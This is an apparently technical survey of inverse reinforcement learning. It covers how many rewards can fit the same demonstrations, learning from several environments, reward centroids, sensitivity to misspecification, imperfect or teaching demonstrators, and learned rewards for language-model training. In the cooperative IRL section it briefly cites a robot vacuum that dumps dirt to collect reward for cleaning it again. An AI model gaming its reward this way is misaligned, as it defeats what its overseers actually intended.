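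An expert who cares only about A, with weights $(1, 0)$, and one who cares only about pressing the left button, with weights $(0, 1)$, both press left. Every policy earns the same under both rewards, so no demonstrations in this room can distinguish them, and the entropy assumption does not help. (The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with $f(A) = 2$ and $f = 0$ elsewhere.) If the room is rewired so that the left button leads to B and the middle one to A, the first expert presses the middle button and the second still presses left. A learner that matched the expert perfectly in the old room but recovered the wrong reward would earn none of the expert's reward in the new room.

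Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Inverse Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all rewards that fit an expert who values entropy:

$$R_f(s,a) = \beta\ln\pi_E(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s') \mid s,a],$$

for any function $f$ of the state. A table of rewards for 25 states and four actions has 100 entries, and the behaviour leaves 25 numbers free. The last term contains the dynamics, which is why rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another.

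Well-chosen features can remove much of this freedom. The triangle's original features describe only the destinations, so the learner could not represent a preference for the left button. The designer's choice of features, rather than the demonstrations, rules out that preference.

### Watching the expert under several dynamics

Adding demonstrations from the rewired room could help resolve the ambiguity. In the old room, pressing left gives feature totals of $(1, 1)$ and pressing any other button gives $(0, 0)$, so behaviour depends only on $w_1 + w_2$. In the new room, the three buttons give $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, so behaviour depends on each weight separately. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, for experts who value entropy, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

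*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments to use when demonstrations are expensive but the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight or position of an object. The learner chooses an environment from a fixed list for each new demonstration. It fits a single weight vector to all the data by minimizing the sum, over the environments, of a loss like that of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour.

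The curvature of the loss in each environment measures how much a demonstration there would reveal about each direction of the weights. In the old room, the curvature is zero in the direction that trades a liking for A against a liking for the left button. The algorithm first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the environment whose curvature is largest relative to what the learner has already collected.

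After this warm-up, the learner's largest shortfall in any listed environment falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on how many directions of the weights can be learned from the listed environments, not on how many environments are listed. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for directions that matter there but have no effect on behaviour in any listed environment. More demonstrations do not remove this term.

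Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten environments. The table shows the largest shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, all pairs of training environments differ to a similar degree. In the second, some pairs differ much more than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
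|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes simply from having several environments. Active choice matters when the differences are uneven, because cycling then wastes demonstrations on environments that provide little information. With a single environment, cloning did better than IRL in both columns, which fits poorly with the idea that rewards transfer better than policies.

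In another test, with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up, so the warm-up in the theory seems too cautious.

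These results assume that the expert follows the entropy model with a known $\beta$ in every environment. If the assumed $\beta$ is wrong, the bounds gain an error term proportional to the expert's shortfall under the assumed model. All tests used simulated experts that fit the model exactly.

### Choosing one reward from those that fit

Sometimes the learner has demonstrations from only one environment and must act in another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing methods by how they handle the multiple rewards that fit the demonstrations. Some pick any of these rewards, without a guarantee that it is correct. Others optimise for the worst case among them, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average shortfall over all of them.

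Minimising the average shortfall is the same as planning for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. This is because the best achievable value under each reward does not depend on the learner's policy, and the value of that policy is linear in the reward.

But the average depends on how we spread probability over rewards. Spreading it evenly sounds neutral, yet it can favour some policies. On the triangle, if each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between $-1$ and 1, A is the best destination with probability 37.5%, B with 37.5% and C with 25%. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the values and advantages that a reward produces, where an advantage is the gain or loss from taking a particular action first. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy gets the same share of the rewards. The centroid for an optimal, deterministic expert then has a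 simple form, after rescaling:

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there,}\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes another action,}\\ 1/|A| & \text{if the expert never visits } s.\end{cases}$$

For an expert who values entropy and can reach every state, the centroid is $\ln\pi_E(a \mid s)$, which is the formula of Belomestny and colleagues with $f = 0$, divided by $\beta$. Belomestny and colleagues instead choose from the same set by taking the $f$ that minimizes the average squared reward along the expert's path, and they prove how fast an estimate of that reward converges. Both rules give a unique reward, but neither is based on evidence that the expert holds it.

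The deterministic centroid needs few demonstrations, because the learner only has to see each state on the expert's path once. If the expert visits 25 states, each in at least 10% of episodes, about 62 demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability. Each episode must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward.

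In a new environment, the centroid tends to make the learner repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid on a grid where the expert moved right for a few squares and stopped. They then reversed the effect of every arrow. The learner mostly tried to replay the expert's actions, as did a comparison policy designed to mimic the expert.

In the button example, with the same demonstrations, the discount factor alone determines whether the learner presses the button the expert pressed or goes where the expert went. Suppose the expert always pressed left in the old room and the learner now stands in the rewired one, where the middle button leads to A. With $\gamma = 1/2$, pressing left earns 1 for copying the expert and another $\tfrac13$ in B, a state the expert never visited. Pressing the middle button earns nothing at first and then 1 in total for copying the expert's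 actions in A, so the learner presses left and ends up in B. If $\gamma$ is above 0.6, the reward in A outweighs what pressing left earns, and the learner presses the middle button.

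## When the expert is a person: mistakes, missing features and human objectives

The guarantees for feature matching assume that the listed features capture everything the reward depends on, and they ensure only that the learner does about as well as the expert. Both limitations matter more when the expert is a person, because people care about things nobody thought to list and they make mistakes.

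### Features missing from the list

Suppose the true reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) + e(s)$, where the residual $e(s)$ is the part that the features miss, and it never exceeds $\varepsilon_R$ in either direction. A policy's value is then

$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

The last term lies between $-\varepsilon_R H$ and $\varepsilon_R H$. In the worst case it is as high as possible for the expert and as low as possible for the learner, so

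$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \le w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi)) + \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a residual of 0.05, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly can still earn 10 less than the expert, when the most any policy can earn is about 100. More demonstrations and rounds do not reduce this loss.

Abbeel and Ng describe the effect as a graceful degradation of order $\varepsilon_R$. That is correct if $\gamma$ is treated as a constant, but a reader might expect a loss of about 0.1 rather than 10. Syed and Schapire's error term for MWAL, $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, includes the dependence on the horizon. As a share of the largest possible value, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon_R$, here 10%, for any discount factor.

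An expert who knows about a harm missing from the feature list steers away from it, but the learner has no reason to. The residuals are therefore less likely to cancel than if they were unrelated to behaviour.

We can see this by adding a destination D to the triangle. D has the same features as A, $(1,0)$, but also a harm that no feature records. If each feature adds 0.5 to the reward and the harm subtracts 1, the reward per step is 0.5 at A and B and $-0.5$ at D. Expert 1 goes to A in 70% of runs and to B in 30%, so its average reward per step is 0.5. A learner that goes to D in 70% of runs and to B in 30% has the same feature expectations as the expert, $(0.7, 0.3)$, but its average reward per step is $-0.2$.

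A and D tie under every weight vector, so with projection, max-margin and MWAL, the learner's choice depends on how its planner breaks ties. Maximum entropy IRL splits the runs evenly between A and D, so 35% of them go to D.

The demonstrations show that Expert 1 never goes to D, but averaging the features loses this information. Behavioural cloning would avoid D because it uses the expert's actions, and GAIL would avoid it with enough data because it uses the full pattern of visits. Apprenticeship learning ignores whatever the features omit. This was an advantage in the earlier driving example, where the learner didn't have to copy a driver's habit of passing on the left, but it also means the learner can ignore a harm.

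A designer who suspects a problem can give D its own feature. The expert's total for that feature is zero, so a learner that matches the expert's features has to stay away from D. Extra features require few additional demonstrations when error is measured by the largest error in any single feature. But the learner must also copy the expert on every added feature, including the expert's mistakes.

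The record can also lack something the expert saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a doctor whose treatment looks like an error in the data but was close to optimal given what the doctor could observe at the bedside. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, a missing observation is a plausible explanation. For example, Expert 2 might have gone to C only when a sign at the start showed that A and B were closed.

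### Copying mistakes or inferring goals

If Expert 2 goes to C by mistake, a learner that matches features makes the same mistake equally often. Abbeel and Ng allow for such mistakes, since they assume only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. MWAL's game value gives some protection against a poor expert, but only if the designer knows the signs of the features. Otherwise, to do better, a learner has to infer what the expert was trying to achieve, which requires a model of how the expert's goals lead to actions, including mistakes.

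Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such a model a planner. It takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The learner observes the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward. Any reward at all is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. For an expert who always goes to A, these four explanations fit equally well:

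| How the expert plans | The expert's reward | What a robot maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| chooses what earns most | 1 for the first feature | go to A |
| chooses what earns least | −1 for the first feature | avoid A |
| goes to A whatever the reward | zero everywhere | anything |
| takes the action that pays most immediately | 1 for each action the expert takes, 0 for others | copy the expert |

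Observing the expert in several environments helped with the ambiguities of the previous section but does not help here, because someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its negative behave identically in every environment.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. With one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, any such program also produces the policy. A few more instructions then build the degenerate pairs in the last two rows of the table, so these pairs are never much more complex than the simplest explanation. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's reward from its opposite.

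They also argue that the explanation people would recognise as reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational differ between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is informal, and they state its conclusion as a conjecture.

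A serious objection to the conjecture is that a true account of someone's goals and biases can be very complicated and still be the shortest program that generates their behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then need a slightly longer program, which would derive them from the true account. The argument may also apply too widely, because similar reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. Given a complete history of the universe, one could write "laws" that simply list every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

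This objection can be partly answered. People pay more for chocolate that tastes better, and also after seeing a high irrelevant number. A program can predict both effects without labelling one a preference and the other a bias, so the shortest predictor of behaviour may not distinguish between them. The negated reward is also a problem whether or not the conjecture holds. If a simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, but which explanation is longer may depend on the programming language.

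Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about goals and rationality that observation alone cannot supply, not that it is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. A weak assumption of this kind, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the second and third rows of the table. It does not settle whether Expert 2 likes C a little, chooses carelessly or misreads the signs.

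One could also learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) did this with a neural network that imitates planning. The learned planner could lead to better rewards than a wrong assumption about the expert's biases, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

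### When the model of the expert is wrong

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with systematic biases and found that treating them as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. But with the correct model of the bias, an irrational person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. This can happen because how often someone makes errors may depend on how much reward those errors lose, whereas a perfectly rational person makes none.

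Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for the standard models of behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward useless. This is because potential-based shaping cancels only under the discount factor used to construct it.

On the triangle, suppose the expert always goes to B, has a discount factor of 0.51 and cares only about the second feature. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.50. One reward that fits the expert's behaviour gives +1 per step in B, -50 for entering A and +50 for each later step in A. At 0.50, the later rewards in A add up to 50 and cancel the penalty for entering, so B is the best destination, as observed. At 0.51, they add up to 52.04, so A is worth 2.04, while B is worth only 1.04. A learner that plans with this reward and the correct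 discount factor therefore goes to A and gets nothing that the expert values.

An algorithm need not choose such a strange reward; the theorem shows only that the reward is consistent with the behaviour. The triangle's original features rule it out, because they cannot express a penalty for entering a state. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the set of rewards as a possible remedy, but this requires the restricted set to contain the true reward, and that assumption failed for state D.

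Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the assumed dynamics, and another for small errors in the observed policy. The result about policies is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of error ignores the scale of the reward. Under the entropy model, someone with weights of $(0.01, 0)$ goes to A in 33.6% of runs and someone with weights of $(-0.01, 0)$ in 33.1%, so it would take a great many demonstrations to tell these opposite preferences apart. A learner that guesses wrong loses only 0.01 because the preference is so weak, but Skalse and Abate's measure counts the guess as the largest possible mistake.

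Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that a wrong assumption about how random the expert is does not change the inferred ranking of policies. In the entropy model, doubling $\beta$ only doubles the inferred weights, so Expert 2's become $(1.83, 0.81)$ instead of $(0.92, 0.41)$. Villin and colleagues use the same fact to extend their guarantees to some mistaken experts. If the expert behaves in every environment as though following one reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert would. The extended guarantees cover an expert who is slightly confused about the task, but not one whose errors change from one environment to the next.

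All these analyses treat the expert's behaviour as fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning. Someone who first tried C and later settled on A could produce the same average as an experienced person who likes both, and we could tell them apart only by the order of the recordings.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour, without modelling errors. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the learner keeps those that satisfy every limit.

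In the triangle example, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, the first weight must lie between 0.417 and 0.625 if Expert 2 loses at most 0.2. Another demonstrator, who always goes to A and loses at most 0.1, narrows the range to 0.45–0.625. Neither demonstrator needs to be optimal. If we had assumed that Expert 2 loses at most 0.05, no weights would fit, because Expert 2's smallest possible loss is the game value, 0.1. When no weights fit, a loss limit, an assumed sign of a weight or the feature list is wrong.

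The limits are also the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for. If someone who always goes to A really wanted to avoid A, their loss would be far above any reasonable limit, so the limits rule out the negated reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that enough imperfect demonstrators can identify the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, provided their combined knowledge covers the task. They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the highest achievable learned reward, with one demonstrator and with 20, averaged over 20 maps.

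| Demonstrators | Intersecting limits | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| Each knows one shortcut | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |

In the second test, nobody's behaviour was close to optimal. Maximum entropy IRL learned almost nothing from the additional people, because it favours what most people do, and most of them missed any given shortcut. The limits let the learner combine what each person knew.

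The weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by checking performance on separate data, but this check requires some knowledge of the right behaviour. Their method also chooses among the remaining rewards using a baseline policy that the designer believes is much worse than the demonstrators.

### Experts who know they are teaching

People who demonstrate a task for a robot usually know that it is watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it as the person acts.

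In their example, the reward is $\theta$ for each paperclip and $1-\theta$ for each staple, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If the person maximises the value of their own production, they make two paperclips when $\theta$ is above one half and two staples when it is below. After seeing two staples, the robot's mean estimate of $\theta$ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. The person's staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 45.9, a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as a sign of near-indifference and makes 50 of each, the person's items are worth 1 and the robot's 50. The total of 51 is about 4 higher, although the person's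 own production is worth 0.02 less.

Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth $92\theta$, two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, and the mixed choice is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each when $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting optimally in isolation is not always the best way to teach, even if the robot expects the person to act that way.

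Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the expected total in this example only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3. The benefit is largest when $\theta$ is near one half, where the total rises from 46 to 51.

They found larger differences in a simulated navigation task, where the robot used maximum entropy IRL and the rewards had 3 or 10 features. An expert who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rewards elsewhere. An instructive demonstrator visited other rewarding areas too. Across 500 random rewards, the robot lost significantly less reward after the instructive demonstrations. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment did not measure how well people teach.

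Teaching can mislead a learner that only matches features. On the triangle, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0.6 might visit both to show that B is worth something. A learner that infers a reward and then plans can go to A every time, but a feature matcher would go to B as often as the teacher did. The person and the robot therefore need to agree on what a demonstration means. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger versions of the game solvable and dropped the requirement that the person be fully rational. In their solutions the person still teaches, and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching.

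### A person's reward or a test for expert-like behaviour

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a machine should learn what a person wants instead of being given an objective, because people often misstate what they want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each piece of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. They add that the robot should not adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

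In his Arbital comparison, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats the weights in each round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier. He describes the procedure as imitation that copies every quirk a linear function of the features can detect and never does better than the expert. This description fits the algorithm well, because the projection method's weights shrink to zero once the learner matches the expert, while a person's reward would still rank policies at that point.

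His example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The classifier detects the star, and a learner trained to collect stars may end up with very few points even if it could have scored as well as the human. Suppose the human scores 0.8 on average and collects a star in half of the games. Writing each policy as its average score and star frequency, the learner can play for points, which gives $(0.8, 0)$, or chase stars, which gives $(0.1, 0.1)$. Starting from the first policy, the projection method's weights are $(0, 0.5)$, so the planner returns the star-chasing policy. If only the score matters, that policy is much worse than the first, but the mixture nearest to the human uses it in just 10% of games and still scores 0.73. Mixing limits the loss here, but a method that keeps only its latest policy would not have this protection.

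Christiano suggests that the human should inspect the classifier and stop doing whatever lets it identify them, as long as they can still achieve their goal. Here, they would stop collecting stars. This is another form of teaching, in which people adapt their demonstrations to what the learner can do. He also argues that imitation need not stop at human level, because the demonstrators could themselves use AI. He thinks a bigger problem is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the goal another way.

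A learned reward that captures a person's goal should rate a better way of achieving it above the person's own behaviour. A classifier of expert-like behaviour need not do this, and may score the improvement lower because the expert would not have done it.

### Rewards from demonstrations for language models

The same question arises for large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers often train these models by supervised fine-tuning on good answers, which is behavioural cloning. They also use reinforcement learning, but that needs a reward, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer. Many tasks have good examples but no such check.

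A 2024 method by Sun and van der Schaar, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), learns a reward model from expert answers instead of human comparisons between answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning already produces a reward of sorts, because under standard assumptions the log-probability of each token equals a task reward plus a shaping term that cancels out along the text. The fine-tuned model does not reveal which part is the task reward, which is the same ambiguity as in the formula of Belomestny and colleagues.

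In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic on worked solutions. They warn that a critic trained only to separate expert text from model text learns to recognise style. They therefore train theirs to count a model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and to count expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad. They then train the language model with the critic's score as its reward.

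On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions written by people, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 reached 85.8% accuracy with the learned reward, against 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning. Across three models and three sets of problems, the learned reward did better in seven of nine cases. That count uses the best of three versions of the reward in each case, which favours the method. The choice of version made a large difference, as scoring every token instead of only the last gave 38.4% in the same GSM8K test. When a problem has one right answer, checking agreement with an expert who is right also checks correctness, so the critic had more information than demonstrations alone would give in a task such as writing an essay.

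In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use no such check. A single language model serves as both the writer and the critic. The critic receives an expert answer and a generated answer to the same question and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The writer earns reward when the critic picks wrongly, and some reward for a tie. They first tried a critic that judged one answer at a time, but it had the same weakness as GAIL's classifier. As the writer improved, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable.

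The method outperformed supervised fine-tuning and other training methods that need no answer checker. Its accuracy was 13.7 points higher than the best of these on a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, and 8.2 points higher on harder mathematics. In poetry writing, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher, with the language model GPT-5 as the judge.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) return to judging one answer at a time, but with a separate judge that can be larger than the writer. The writer's reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer came from the reference set. Bou and colleagues skip the judge's updates when it is too accurate, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the writer. On four-digit multiplication, this method matched training with an exact correctness check.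 On a programming version of the number puzzle, supervised fine-tuning reached about 45%. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge beat training with the exact check, but only after 4,000 steps, and they trained their method for longer than the baselines.

They suggest that the judge first relies on superficial differences, such as length and wording. Once the writer has learned to match those, the judge has to use deeper ones. Multiplication suits this process because the answer is a single number with almost no room for style, so the writer can resemble the reference only by being correct.

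Open-ended writing is different. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles alone. Scientists and a panel of language models found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models. This is successful imitation as Christiano describes it, and the judge may have learned a good deal about what makes an abstract convincing. But the test did not measure whether the proposed research was worth funding, which is what a grant committee wants to know.
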